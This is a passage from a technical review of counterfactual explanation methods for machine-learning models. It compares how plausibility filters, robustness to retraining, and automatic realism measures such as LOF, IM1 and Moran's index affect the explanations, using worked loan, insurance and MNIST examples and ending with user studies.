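Sparsity and proximity hardly conflict with each other, but both conflict with plausibility. Ranks give only the order of the algorithms, not how much further the plausible counterfactuals lie.

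In one example from the Adult data, the extra distance comes from changes in age and working hours. A 52-year-old woman who works 60 hours a week is predicted to earn less than $50,000. The sparsity and proximity variants add a capital gain of $5,178. The plausibility variant adds the same gain and raises her age to 54. The real case has both of these changes and also works ten fewer hours a week. The capital gain alone changes the prediction, so the two extra years only make her more typical of people with such gains.

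Mazzine and Martens (2021), in *A Framework and Benchmarking Study for Counterfactual Generating Methods on Tabular Data*, tested ten algorithms on 22 datasets with nine measures. They found no best algorithm, because performance depended heavily on the dataset, the model and the case being explained. The papers that introduced the algorithms used between one and four datasets each, so their results were weak evidence of how the methods would perform on other datasets.

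Realistic counterfactuals can lie much further away when a case has many features. *If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations* reproduces an example in which Delaney and colleagues looked for a counterfactual to a recording of brain signals. The nearest real recording from the other class was 38.29 away. Wachter and colleagues' method produced an artificial recording only 3.88 away, but it contained a spike that put it outside the distribution of the data. Real recordings differ slightly at almost every moment, and these differences add to the distance even when they are unrelated to the class. According to the paper, users would probably not find either recording plausible, so the tenfold increase in distance may not have made the explanation much more convincing to them.

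*P2CE* (de Oliveira, Valdrighi and Raimundo, 2026) measures the distance itself. It adds a filter for unrealistic profiles to MAPOCAM, an earlier method that searches a grid of possible changes. The filter is an isolation forest, a set of decision trees that treats a case as an outlier if it takes only a few splits to separate it from the rest. The table shows averages for 50 people per dataset who received the unfavourable prediction from a logistic regression model. Distance is the average change in the numerical features, in standard deviations. A separate detector, fitted to held-out data, counted the outliers.

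| Data | Distance without filter | Distance with filter | Outliers without filter | Outliers with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 0.093 | 0.093 | 0% | 0% |
| Credit-card default | 0.274 | 0.276 | 8% | 6% |
| Adult | 0.138 | 0.171 | 16% | 2% |

On German Credit, the closest counterfactuals already passed the filter, so it added no distance. On Adult, the filter added 24% on average, but that figure doesn't show how the increase was distributed. If it fell entirely on the 16% of people whose closest counterfactuals were outliers, each would have to go about 0.21 further, which is more than the average distance for everyone.

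The exact figure for Adult is doubtful. Without one of its shortcuts, the method averaged a larger distance, 0.183, but a shortcut that only skips parts of the grid cannot help an exact search find a closer counterfactual.

Earlier results also vary widely. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues' density weighting made actions only 4% to 8% larger, while Artelt and Hammer's threshold more than doubled the median distance on the iris dataset. The increase depends on how strict the requirement is and whether the data lie along the shortest route.

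### Whether the extra distance protects against retraining

The applicant may need a year to earn or save more, and the bank may have a new model by then. Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci found that counterfactuals supported by the data were more likely to remain valid under other models. Brughmans and colleagues explain that the closest counterfactual may lie far from the data, where another model trained on the same cases may classify it differently.

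The loan example shows that this is only one of two ways to fail. NICE found a profile with an income of 36 and savings of 6. Another profile keeps the income at 30 and raises savings to 12. Both are at a distance of 8, but only the NICE profile is near the data. The table shows their scores under the present model and two possible successors, all with a cut-off of 60.

| Model | Income 36, savings 6 | Income 30, savings 12 |
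|---|---|---|
| Present model | 60.5 | 66.5 |
| Savings above 6 no longer count | 60.5 | 54.5 |
| Each unit of savings counts 1.8 instead of 2 | 59.3 | 64.1 |

The first successor does not count savings above 6, perhaps because the bank has few records of them. The NICE profile remains valid because it doesn't depend on that region. The second successor changes the rule slightly everywhere, and the NICE profile fails because it passed by only half a point. Closeness to the data protects a counterfactual against changes to the rule where the bank had little evidence, but the counterfactual also needs a margin above the cut-off. Additional distance can provide either protection.

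Brughmans and colleagues' results are consistent with this. The second model judged 94.3% of the real cases valid, compared with 68.3% of the sparse counterfactuals (see the earlier table). Part of the advantage probably arises because NICE chooses correctly classified cases, which another accurate model is also likely to classify correctly. The figure was 85.6% for a similar method that returns the nearest real case without checking its true class.

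The reverse test generated counterfactuals for the forest and checked them on the neural network. The plausibility variant scored 69.6% and DiCE 76.0%, although DiCE's counterfactuals ranked among the least plausible. DiCE found counterfactuals for only 63% of the cases, so the comparison is not quite fair, but the result suggests that a counterfactual can remain valid on another model without being close to the data.

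According to Jiang and colleagues, the experiments by Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci also showed that plausible counterfactuals remained valid far less than 100% of the time. For linear models, a higher score is enough to ensure some forms of robustness, meaning that the counterfactual stays valid when conditions change, but it may not be enough for complex models. Jiang and colleagues say the relation between a counterfactual's distance from the original input and its robustness is poorly understood for models such as neural networks.

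Turbal, Voitsitska and Semenova (2026), in *ElliCE*, build the margin into the search. They consider all models whose loss is within a small tolerance ε of the best model's, known as the Rashomon set, and approximate this set by an ellipsoid. For a linear model with weights θ, a counterfactual x′ must satisfy

θ·x′ − √(2ε · x′ᵀ H⁻¹ x′) ≥ t

The first term is the current model's score, and t is the cut-off. The second term is the most the score can fall under any model in the ellipsoid. H measures how quickly the loss rises as the weights change, so the score can fall further in directions that the data constrain only weakly. Turbal and colleagues prove that, for linear models, the distance increases with ε. For neural networks, the proof covers only the last-layer representation, not the original features.

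For neural networks, they tested counterfactuals against three sets of alternative models, made by retraining with different random seeds, adding random noise to the weights, and making small adversarial changes to them. A counterfactual survived only if every model in the set gave it the desired class. The table compares ElliCE with T:Rex, another method designed for robustness. In this comparison, both chose counterfactuals from the training data. Each cell gives the share that survived, followed by the average distance.

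| Data and method | Retraining | Random noise | Adversarial changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| FICO credit data, ElliCE | 100%, 3.53 | 100%, 4.91 | 100%, 5.06 |
| FICO credit data, T:Rex | 83%, 3.12 | 1%, 3.07 | 0%, 2.77 |
| German Credit, ElliCE | 100%, 3.48 | 100%, 4.32 | 100%, 4.00 |
| German Credit, T:Rex | 99%, 3.47 | 97%, 4.03 | 99%, 4.23 |

On FICO, almost none of T:Rex's counterfactuals survived the two harder tests, although all were real cases. ElliCE's survived, but they were 60% to 83% further away in those tests. On diabetes data, Turbal and colleagues also tried PROPLACE, which keeps counterfactuals among combinations of realistic cases. Only 48% of these survived retraining, and 8% survived the adversarial changes. Counterfactuals from all the methods passed a check for outliers, so closeness to the data did not distinguish those that survived from those that failed.

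The tests with altered weights favor ElliCE, which assumes that new models stay close to the old one. A bank that retrains on next year's applicants may get a model outside ElliCE's ellipsoid. Even so, the results suggest that plausibility cannot replace robustness. An applicant who wants advice that still holds after the model changes needs a method that provides a margin for such changes as well as plausibility.

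### Offering several trade-offs

A method can return several counterfactuals and let the person choose, instead of fixing one balance between distance and other aims. A counterfactual is Pareto-optimal if no other candidate is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one. P²CE's three objectives are the average change in the numerical features, the largest change in any of them, and the number of features changed.

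de Oliveira and colleagues apply their filter during the search, and the timing matters. In the loan example, suppose the objectives are total change and number of features changed. Raising savings by 4.75 is the best option on both, so it is the only Pareto-optimal counterfactual. If the bank removes unrealistic options afterwards, the applicant gets nothing. If it removes them first, she can still learn about the counterfactual with an income of 35 and savings of 6.25. Suppose the data also include people who earn 39.5 and have saved 4. She could then choose between a total change of 7.25 spread over two features and a change of 9.5 in income alone.

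The filter often worsens the options only slightly when there are several objectives, too. de Oliveira and colleagues score each set of options from 0 to 1, with higher scores for sets that achieve lower costs across the objectives. For a neural network on Adult, filtering cut the share of outliers from 58% to 11% and lowered the score only from 0.42 to 0.40. For boosted trees on the same data, outliers fell from 14% to 1%, but the score fell from 0.58 to 0.48. P²CE relies on an approximation that can make it miss good options, so the filter may not account for the whole drop in score.

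One person's results show the limits of this kind of choice. The person worked 30 hours a week, had no degree and was unmarried. P²CE offered three ways to reach a high predicted income:

- marry, work 36 hours a week and have a capital gain of $7,520
- marry and work 52 hours a week
- marry and get a degree

The three options from P²CE combine different changes, but all of them require marriage, so none suits someone who does not want to marry. MAPOCAM found an option without marriage, which combined a degree, a government job and a capital loss, but the outlier detector flagged it. Two of the P²CE options also had a predicted probability of 0.50, right at the cut-off, so a slightly different model might put them below it. Users can set a higher cut-off, but the options will then be further from the original instance.

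P²CE still fixes one trade-off in advance, because a profile either passes the filter or does not. MOC, which repeatedly combines and alters candidates, treats closeness to the data as another objective, so users can see how much extra distance each improvement requires. It also treats validity as an objective, so some of its suggestions may not change the outcome.

### When the requirements leave no candidate

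Each requirement may be easy to meet separately even when no counterfactual meets them all. Fernandes Machado and Huang encountered this with insurance models that predict a number, such as the expected frequency of claims, instead of a class. They want a recommendation that lowers the prediction to a target, changes only what the customer controls, and is reliable. They test reliability with conformal prediction, which here puts a range around each predicted number, and require the upper end of the range to meet the target too. The ranges are usually wider where data are sparse, so profiles well represented in the data are more likely to pass.

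One of their datasets describes 98,058 artificial car-insurance policies modelled on a Canadian scheme. Drivers can change three of the nine features: rush-hour driving, extreme acceleration and extreme braking. One driver had a predicted claim frequency of 22% and a target of 20%. Avoiding extreme acceleration lowered the prediction to 18%, but the upper end of the range was 35%. One recommendation that passed the test was to give up rush-hour driving and extreme braking, which lowered the prediction to 10% and the upper end to 20%. Another was to drive mostly in the morning rush hour instead of the evening one and avoid extreme acceleration and braking, which lowered the prediction to 7% and the upper end to 18%.

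Few recommendations passed the test, even though it used ranges with only 80% coverage. The table shows the results for 1,000 drivers. WhatIf returns the nearest real cases. Distance runs from 0 to 1, and the last column compares distances only for drivers who received at least one reliable recommendation.

| Method | Recommendations that met the target | Reliable recommendations | Average distance | Extra distance for reliability |
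|---|---|---|---|---|
| WhatIf | 100% | 3.34% | 0.164 | 0.118 |
| NICE | 100% | 3.78% | 0.135 | 0.151 |
| MOC | 74% | 0.23% | 0.122 | 0.167 |
| DiCE | 100% | 2.98% | 0.177 | 0.105 |

Requiring recommendations to pass the reliability test increased each method's average distance by between 59% and 137%. The recommendations that passed changed an average of 2.69 of the three available features, compared with 1.40 without the test, so drivers had almost no room for further changes. With 95% coverage, at most 1.08% of any method's recommendations passed.

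The test's benefit to drivers is less certain than its name suggests. At 80% coverage, it ensures that at most 20% of all policyholders pass and still have an outcome above the target. If only 15% of policyholders pass, this limit holds even if all of their outcomes are above the target. Fernandes Machado and Huang also point out that the guarantee applies to policyholders drawn from the population, not to the particular profile a search selects.

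Their other dataset contains 57,832 flood-insurance claims from Florida, and the model predicts damage as a share of the insured value. For the policyholders they examined, no candidate passed the test even at 80% coverage. They therefore dropped the test and preferred candidates whose intervals had the lowest upper ends, which gives no guarantee. For one house with a predicted loss of 0.46 and a target of about 0.41, moving some of the contents upstairs reduced the prediction to 0.31, but the upper end was 0.56. The preferred recommendations changed two features and had upper ends of 0.52 and 0.45, still above the target.

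Another policyholder received a recommendation to move belongings and turn a crawlspace into a finished basement. The model associated finished basements with smaller and more predictable losses, but building one would not necessarily reduce flood damage. Fernandes Machado and Huang acknowledge that their method assumes such associations are causal without checking.

Requiring some features to stay unchanged can also leave no candidates. For WhatIf and NICE, Fernandes Machado and Huang look for real policyholders who match the customer on every category the customer cannot change and are similar on the fixed numerical features. If nobody qualifies, they accept those who match on the most categories. The method may then start from someone who differs from the customer in a fixed category. The customer cannot follow the recommendation if it copies that category, and if the method restores the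 customer's own value, the result no longer describes a real policyholder.

A similar problem arises even under the full matching rule, because the method overwrites the fixed numerical features with the customer's values. This may explain why WhatIf's recommendations for drivers did not coincide with real cases, even though the method starts from real cases.

When no counterfactual meets every requirement, the insurer should tell the customer which requirement failed. For the flood policyholders, some permitted changes did lower the predicted loss enough. They were better off than people whose predictions no permitted action can change, because they could still act on uncertain advice if the change took little effort, such as carrying furniture upstairs.

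## Whether automatic measures capture these properties

The outlier rates, ranks and likelihoods in these comparisons are calculated from formulas, without human input. But *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026) finds no clear guidelines on which formulas to use, beyond a check that the counterfactual is valid. It also observes that papers introducing new methods generally show them beating older ones on selected measures. The value of such a result depends on which properties of a counterfactual affect its score.

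### Distance to real cases

The simplest measure of data-manifold closeness is the mean distance from a counterfactual x′ to its k nearest training cases, x₍₁₎ to x₍ₖ₎:

closeness(x′) = (1/k) Σᵢ ‖x′ − x₍ᵢ₎‖

Lower values mean that x′ is closer to the data. *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (Liedeker, Ell and colleagues, 2026) uses the L1 distance and k = 5. A catalogue of measures from DFKI, a German research centre for AI, lists variants that search either the whole dataset or only the desired class, and some that divide the result by a typical distance in the data.

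Suppose the bank has approved three applicants, listed here as income, savings and age. The table gives the L1 distance from each applicant to the closest counterfactual, which raises only savings, and to the alternative with a higher income.

| Approved applicant | Distance to (30, 8.75, 25) | Distance to (35, 6.25, 25) |
|---|---|---|
| (35, 6.5, 25) | 5 + 2.25 + 0 = 7.25 | 0 + 0.25 + 0 = 0.25 |
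| (36, 6, 26) | 6 + 2.75 + 1 = 9.75 | 1 + 0.25 + 1 = 2.25 |
| (38, 5.5, 24) | 8 + 3.25 + 1 = 12.25 | 3 + 0.75 + 1 = 4.75 |
| Mean (k = 3) | 9.75 | 2.42 |

The alternative scores much better, as it should, but the score doesn't measure whether the applicant can earn £5,000 more. If the records also included three approved 44-year-olds with an income of 30 and savings of 4, the counterfactual that requires her to wait 19 years would get the best possible score, 0.

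The score is also an imperfect test of realism. The approved applicant with an income of 38 is real, but she scores 3.17, even with her own record counted at a distance of zero. That is worse than the invented profile's 2.42, because the mean distance is lowest in the middle of a group.

The trust score also takes the other classes into account. It divides the mean distance to the k nearest cases of the closest other class by the mean distance to the k nearest cases of the predicted class:

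trust(x′) = d_other / d_predicted

If the three nearest refused applicants were 7.8 away from the closest counterfactual on average, its trust score would be 7.8 / 9.75 = 0.8. A value below 1 means the profile resembles refused applicants more than approved ones. But a profile 50 away from the approved applicants and 100 away from the refused ones would score 2, even though it is far from both groups.

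### Local outlier factor

A distance of 9.75 may be ordinary where real cases are spread out and extreme where they are crowded together. The local outlier factor (LOF) allows for this by comparing the density around x′ with the density around its neighbours. Let d_k(o) be the distance from a real case o to its own k-th nearest neighbour. The calculation has three steps:

reach(x′, o) = max{d_k(o), d(x′, o)}

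density(x′) = 1 / (mean of reach(x′, o) over the k nearest real cases o)

LOF(x′) = (mean of density(o) over the same cases) / density(x′)

Turbal and colleagues explain that a value near 1 means x′ lies in a region about as dense as the regions around its neighbours. Higher values mean a sparser region and lower values a denser one. *ExDBSCAN* (2026), which generates counterfactuals for a clustering method, describes 1.5 as the usual cut-off for an outlier.

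With the three approved applicants and k = 2, the closest counterfactual has an LOF of 1.74, so it counts as an outlier. The alternative has an LOF of 0.98 and passes.

### Measures that need another model

The reconstruction error of an autoencoder AE is

‖x′ − AE(x′)‖²

The score that Van Looveren and Klaise gave their digits, called IM1, divides the error of an autoencoder trained on the new class by that of one trained on the original class:

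IM1(x′) = ‖x′ − AE_new(x′)‖² / (‖x′ − AE_old(x′)‖² + ε)

The small constant ε prevents division by zero. A lower ratio means a better match to the new class. However, errors of 200 and 400, which mean that neither autoencoder can copy the image, give the same ratio as errors of 2 and 4. Mahajan and colleagues recommend reporting the two errors separately for this reason, among others.

Another approach is to check whether a second classifier agrees with the one being explained. In *On Quantitative Evaluations of Counterfactuals*, Hvilshøj, Iosifidis and Assent (2021) calculate an oracle score, the share of counterfactuals to which both classifiers assign the same class. Liedeker and colleagues instead multiply the probabilities that the two classifiers give to the desired class, so 0.9 and 0.6 produce a score of 0.54. These scores are meant to detect adversarial changes, which usually work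 only on the model they were made for, but they miss changes that work on both classifiers. The classifiers can also disagree because of a peculiarity of the original one, which an auditor would want the counterfactual to reveal.

Substitutability applies to a whole set of counterfactuals. The researcher trains a simple classifier on them, tests it on real cases, and compares its accuracy with that of a classifier trained on real examples:

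R% = 100 × accuracy(trained on counterfactuals) / accuracy(trained on real cases)

Delaney and colleagues used 50 typical real digits for the comparison, which gave an accuracy of 75.57% on MNIST, so a substitutability of 50% corresponds to an accuracy of about 38%. A set can score well even if some of its counterfactuals make no sense.

### Feasibility as a count of broken rules

Tests of feasibility usually begin with the share of counterfactuals that break a rule:

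violation rate = (counterfactuals with x′ − x outside A(x)) / (all counterfactuals)

The violation rate for the same explanations can change with the action set A(x), which contains the changes that the researcher has decided to allow. In the loan example, one counterfactual added 19 years to the applicant's age, another added 4.75 to her savings, and the third added 5 to her income and 2.25 to her savings. If the only rule is that age cannot fall, none of them breaks it, and the violation rate is 0%. If age can also rise by at most two years, the first counterfactual breaks a rule, and the rate is one in three. If savings can also rise by at most 2, all three break a rule, and the rate is 100%.

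Researchers also report the average cost of the recommended actions, which requires them to assume a cost function. The earlier percentile costs are based on differences between people, which need not match the effort one person would have to make.

Another measure is the share of refused people for whom a method finds a valid counterfactual that obeys the rules. This share has to accompany the average cost, which covers only the people the method helps. Suppose 50 people need an action that costs 1 and another 50 need one that costs 5. A method that helps everyone has an average cost of 3, while a method that fails on all the harder cases has an average of 1 and looks better. The share also depends on which rules are enforced. Kothari and colleagues found that nearly everyone refused by one model seemed to have recourse until they enforced the full set.

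All these figures show whether an explanation follows rules that the researcher wrote. Advice to earn £5,000 more can follow the rules whether the applicant is due a promotion or has just been turned down for one. To find out whether the advice was feasible, researchers would have to follow the people who received it and record who tried, who succeeded and how long it took. Liedeker and colleagues selected seven widely used measures for their study, and none concerns feasibility.

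### Scoring a method by what it optimises

When a method optimises a measure, a good score on that measure shows that the search worked but adds little evidence that the counterfactuals are realistic. *Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles* (2026) tested two solvers on ten datasets, with and without requiring an isolation forest to accept the counterfactual. The share of plausible counterfactuals ranged from 18% to 96% across datasets without this requirement, and was 100% for both solvers on every dataset with it.

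The restricted counterfactuals score 100% because their search accepts only cases that pass the forest's test. The lower figures are more useful because they measure how often an unrestricted search produces a counterfactual that the forest rejects. The forest was set to treat 10% of the training cases as outliers, so about one real case in ten would have failed the same test.

Guerrero and Rojas (2025), in *ACE*, discard any candidate that LOF identifies as an outlier, then measure plausibility with a score calculated from LOF, on which values near 1 are best. In a test on German Credit with 100 randomly chosen applicants, ACE averaged 0.94 and a rival method, BayCon, averaged 0.23. BayCon's low score is informative, but ACE was almost bound to score well because it had already used LOF to remove outliers.

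The circularity can be less direct. Van Looveren and Klaise use an encoder to guide the search and different autoencoders to score the results, but these networks all learn from the same images and so may make the same errors. In the NICE experiments, the plausibility variant used reconstruction error during its search. It ranked almost level with real cases on that measure, but further behind them on distance to the nearest real cases. However, the distance measure has its own bias towards training cases, because each one is at a distance of zero from itself.

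Evaluating a method with a measure it does not use reduces the problem but does not remove it. *Density-Guided Robust Counterfactual Explanations on Tabular Data under Model Multiplicity* (2026) checks its method with both LOF and an isolation forest, and warns against treating either as a gold standard. Both detectors penalise points in sparse regions, so a method that seeks dense regions has an advantage even if it never uses either detector.

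### How settings change the result

The choice of k can determine whether a counterfactual is classed as an outlier. In the loan example, the closest counterfactual has an LOF of 1.74 with k = 2 and 2.9 with k = 1. Both values are above a cut-off of 1.5, but only the value for k = 1 is above a cut-off of 2.

As with proximity, the choice of units can reverse a ranking. The table gives the mean distance to the same three approved applicants for two more profiles that score exactly 60 points with the bank.

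| Profile | Savings in thousands of pounds | Savings in hundreds of pounds |
|---|---|---|
| Income 39.5, savings 4, age 25 | 5.8 | 23.8 |
| Income 30, savings 6, age 36 | 17.7 | 20.7 |

The first profile is closer to the data when savings are in thousands, and the other is closer when they are in hundreds.

Similar problems arise with images. Hvilshøj and colleagues scored the same MNIST counterfactuals with pixel values from −0.5 to 0.5 and again from 0 to 1, training new scoring models each time. For Wachter and colleagues' method, the share that the second classifier confirmed fell from 73% to 48%. The best method on each measure stayed the same, but someone comparing two methods' scores from papers that used different ranges could rank the methods in the wrong order.

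Combining measures into one score requires choosing how to weight and rescale them. Guerrero and Rojas give the number of calls to the classifier a weight of 0.35, distance 0.25 and plausibility 0.125. ACE is designed mainly to need few calls. In 100 tests on one German Credit applicant, ACE's counterfactuals were 7.48 away on average and BayCon's 1. The formula rescales every distance between the smallest and largest result, and a third method averaged about 4,160, so the difference between ACE and BayCon hardly affected their combined scores. ACE scored 0.01 and BayCon 0.33, where lower is better. Without the third method, the difference in distance would have counted heavily against ACE.

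### Many features and unusual people

Density is hard to estimate when each case has many features. If we divide every feature into ten bands, three features give 1,000 combinations, but 20 give 10²⁰, and almost all of those 10²⁰ will be empty in any real dataset. The estimate then depends mostly on assumptions about how density varies between the observed cases.

Distances also become less informative as the number of features grows. If features are independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1, the standard deviation of the L1 distance between two random cases is about 41% of the mean with three features, but only 2.5% with 784, the number of pixels in an MNIST image, so the nearest case is hardly nearer than any other. Real pixels depend on one another, which weakens the effect. Measuring distance in an autoencoder's latent space can also help, but the result then depends on the autoencoder.

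Hvilshøj and colleagues show a related problem with using raw distance to measure how small a change is. They compare two attempts to turn an image of a seven into a nine. The one that still looks like a seven scores about ten times better than the one that looks like a nine, because fewer of its pixels changed.

All these measures judge realism by the training data, so, like density thresholds, they are biased against unusual people. A retired applicant with an income of 15, savings of 12 and an age of 66 has 72 points, so the bank would approve him. His mean distance to the three approved applicants is 68.3, seven times that of the closest counterfactual that scored poorly on the same measure. If the bank has few retired customers, an evaluation on its records will favour methods that never suggest profiles like his. Holding back some of those records for testing does not help, because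 they come from the same customers. The researcher needs data from a wider population, or separate results for groups that the bank's records cover poorly.

### When measures rank the same methods differently

Hvilshøj and colleagues applied several measures to counterfactuals for CelebA-HQ, a collection of face photographs, where the task was to add or remove makeup. Lower values are better for IM1 and FID. ECINN is their earlier method, which uses one network both to classify and to generate images.

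| Method | IM1 | FID | Confirmed by second classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter and colleagues | 0.98 | 205.6 | 82.8% |
| Van Looveren and Klaise | 0.99 | 484.1 | 32.8% |
| ECINN | 1.03 | 98.4 | 89.9% |

ECINN ranked last on IM1 but first on FID and the second classifier. On MNIST, ECINN ranked first on IM1 and the second classifier, but Wachter and colleagues' method ranked first on FID. No measure consistently disagreed with the other two.

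Hvilshøj and colleagues consider ECINN's images the most realistic and conclude that IM1 fails on complex data. They based that conclusion on their own inspection of the images, and ECINN explained a different network from the other two methods. Neither point affects the disagreement between the measures, since each measure scored the same images.

Delaney and colleagues found a similar pattern when they applied four methods to 50 MNIST digits that a network had misclassified. The confidence column gives the average probability of the desired class over repeated runs of the network, each with different units switched off at random. Their version of LOF is centred on zero, and higher values are better.

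| Method | Confidence | IM1 (lower is better) | LOF score | Substitutability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter and colleagues | 0.62 | 1.01 | 0.04 | 42.7% |
| CEM | 0.59 | 1.00 | 0.04 | 43.2% |
| Van Looveren and Klaise | 0.66 | 1.01 | 0.08 | 49.3% |
| REVISE | 0.33 | 1.04 | 0.32 | 45.8% |

REVISE is the most realistic method by LOF but the least realistic by IM1 and confidence. The IM1 differences are small, so the IM1 ranking may mean little, but the differences in LOF and confidence are large. On a collection of quick sketches, REVISE ranked first on IM1 instead of last, though it found no counterfactual for many of the sketches.

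### Every target class and Moran's index

Anyone generating a counterfactual must also choose its target class. An image of a four has nine possible targets in MNIST, and some are much easier to reach than others. In *Does Target Class Matter?*, Kareem, Bosman and colleagues applied five methods to nine network designs, six for MNIST and three for CIFAR-10, and requested a counterfactual in every other class for 100 images. Two of the methods, one following Wachter and colleagues and the other Van Looveren and Klaise, came from the Alibi software library. The other three, PIECE and the simpler Min-Edit and C-Min-Edit, search the latent space of a generative network.

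They also propose a new measure, Moran's index, which geographers use to test whether neighbouring places have similar values. For an image with n pixels it is

I = (n / W) · Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢⱼ (xᵢ − x̄)(xⱼ − x̄) / Σᵢ (xᵢ − x̄)²

Here xᵢ is the brightness of pixel i and x̄ is the average brightness. The weight wᵢⱼ is 1 if pixel j is one of the eight pixels around pixel i and 0 otherwise, and W is the sum of all the weights. The index runs from −1 to 1. In a single row of four pixels, where only adjacent pixels are neighbours, the values 1, 1, 0, 0 give an index of 1/3 and the values 1, 0, 1, 0 give −1. Smooth strokes therefore score high, random dots score about zero and checkerboards score low. Four of the methods turned the same image of a seven into a three. The original image scored 0.723, and three of the counterfactuals scored between 0.685 and 0.728. The fourth, from the prototype method, had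 a checkerboard pattern in one corner and scored 0.451.

The table shows part of the MNIST results. Success is the share of requests that produced a counterfactual of the target class within the time limit. In the next column, an image counts as a success if the method reached at least one target class. The "similarity" column compares each counterfactual with real images of the target class. Kareem and colleagues call this measure implausibility, but higher values are better because their version uses structural similarity.

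| Method | Success, all targets | Success, at least one target | IM1 (lower is better) | Similarity | Moran's index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C-Min-Edit | 69% | 99% | 3.31 | 0.56 | 0.69 |
| Min-Edit | 62% | 98% | 3.46 | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| PIECE | 27% | 79% | 3.03 | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| Alibi, after Wachter and colleagues | 61% | 77% | 1.60 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| Alibi, with prototypes | 67% | 100% | 1.08 | 0.14 | 0.50 |

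Success depended heavily on the target class. PIECE turned fours into nines in 57% of attempts but sevens into sixes in only 9%, so an evaluation with one convenient target per image could make it look much more reliable than it is. Some failures came from the time limit, and others probably came from search settings or errors in the code. The realism scores cover only the successful counterfactuals, which were about a quarter of the requests for PIECE.

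The measures of realism barely agreed. The prototype method was the best of the five by IM1 and the worst by similarity and Moran's index. The rank correlation between IM1 and similarity was 0.014 across 22,877 counterfactuals for MNIST and −0.066 across 12,353 for CIFAR-10. Perfect agreement would be −1, because low IM1 and high similarity are both good. The correlation between Moran's index and similarity was 0.26 for MNIST and 0.17 for CIFAR-10, where perfect agreement would be 1.

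Kareem and colleagues conclude that the measures capture different aspects of plausibility. Some of the measures could also be mostly noise. On MNIST, IM1 averaged close to 3 for three of the methods, with a standard deviation of about 10. The study cannot distinguish between these explanations because it has no independent judgement of which images are realistic. The comparison between methods is also approximate, because most networks had to be trained separately for the Alibi methods and for the others.

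Moran's index takes little computation and needs no training data, but it measures only smoothness. If a method hardly alters an image of a nine, the strokes stay smooth and the image scores well, even though it is supposed to show a seven. The Alibi version of Wachter and colleagues' method made by far the smallest changes on MNIST and scored 0.68, almost as high as PIECE. A high value is therefore weak evidence that an image is realistic, but the index can help to remove images with obvious visual faults, as Kareem and colleagues suggest.

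### What an evaluation should report

*Tabular Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations* (2025) states that no single measure can quantify how good a counterfactual is. *CEL* (2026) tests 14 methods on 18 datasets with the same data splits, classifiers and definitions, because it finds that rankings are otherwise unstable. These common conditions remove accidental differences between papers and make results on each measure comparable, but they don't correct for anything the measure itself fails to capture.

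A minimally informative evaluation would include:

- **Failures.** The share of people or images for which the method found no valid counterfactual, broken down by target class. *CONFEX* (2025) reports a failure rate of this kind.
- **Distance alongside realism, for the same cases.** *ExDBSCAN* recommends reading the two together, since a method can often improve one at the expense of the other.
- **At least two measures of realism, one of which the method did not optimise.** The report should state k, the scaling, the cut-off and the reference data, and whether other reasonable settings change the ranking.
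- **The same scores for real cases that the method has not seen.** If a tenth of real applicants fail the test, a method with no failures is avoiding some real profiles.
- **The rules and the cost function.** Readers need to know who chose them, and how many counterfactuals pass under only the rules that nobody disputes.
- **Results for groups that are rare in the data.** An overall average can look good while the method fails most retired or self-employed applicants.
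- **Some of the worst-scoring counterfactuals.** Readers can then judge whether the measure has found bad explanations or merely unusual ones.

An evaluation with all of these could support a claim that the counterfactuals resemble the data and obey the stated rules. A claim that people find them realistic would also need people's judgements, because Liedeker and colleagues found that the usual measures agree only weakly with human ratings.

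## What people find plausible, achievable and useful

Researchers have built many more methods for generating counterfactuals than they have tested on people. In 2021, *If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations* surveyed 100 methods and reported user tests for only 21% of them (a later passage gives the number as 25). Only seven papers compared their method with a rival in a user study. Many of the other tests compared counterfactuals with no explanation at all, which cannot show whether a realistic counterfactual helps people more than a close one. *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* still cited the same percentages in 2025.

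In an early comparison reported by Delaney and colleagues, Förster and colleagues asked people to rate counterfactuals for typicality, realism and suitability. Förster's own method scored higher on all three than Wachter and colleagues' method. People can evidently notice when a counterfactual is unrealistic, and they seem to find it less suitable as an explanation. The ratings do not measure whether people learned more from the realistic counterfactuals.

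### Learning from close and realistic counterfactuals

In *Keep Your Friends Close and Your Counterfactuals Closer*, Kuhl, Artelt and Hammer (2022) measured learning directly. They expected realistic counterfactuals to work better, because people who repeatedly see cases from the training data should learn better what the data look like.

The participants played an online game in which they fed a pack of aliens. In each of 12 rounds, a player chose up to six leaves from each of five plants, and a decision tree predicted how much the pack would grow or shrink. The data followed a hidden rule. Plant 2 made the pack grow only when combined with one or two leaves of plant 4 or at least four leaves of plant 5. After every second round, the players saw their last two choices and, for each, a counterfactual that would have given a better result. One group saw the closest counterfactuals, while the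 other saw only combinations of leaves that occurred in the training data.

Kuhl and colleagues recruited 100 people and excluded 26 for careless or inattentive play, which left 40 in the closest group and 34 in the other. The closest group finished with larger packs, but the difference was significant only in rounds 11 and 12, not over the whole game. The p-value for round 11, 0.012, does not appear to be corrected for testing 12 rounds. The usual correction multiplies it by 12, which gives 0.14 and is not significant. The difference in round 12 remains significant after this correction.

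The closest group may have learned early even if the gap appears late, because each round multiplies the size of the pack from the round before, so small advantages build up. A pack of 10 that grows by 20% a round reaches 89 after 12 rounds, while one that grows by 30% reaches 233.

The groups gave the explanations similar ratings for helpfulness, with averages of 3.70 and 3.64. The closest group also showed no better grasp of the rule. When Kuhl and colleagues asked which of the five plants mattered, players in the closest group classified 2.85 correctly on average, and those in the other group 3.21. Guessing would give 2.5. The difference was not significant, but the closest group had done better in the game. Closest counterfactuals may therefore have helped people make better choices without helping them explain why those choices were better. That might satisfy an applicant who only wants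 the loan, but not one who wants to understand the decision.

### Computational and psychological plausibility

Kuhl and colleagues explain their result by separating two meanings of plausibility. A counterfactual is computationally plausible if it meets a formal condition, such as belonging to the training data. It is psychologically plausible if people find it believable. Psychologists disagree about what makes a counterfactual believable. Some point to how easy it is to imagine, others to how little it differs from what really happened, how likely it is, or how well it fits what people already know.

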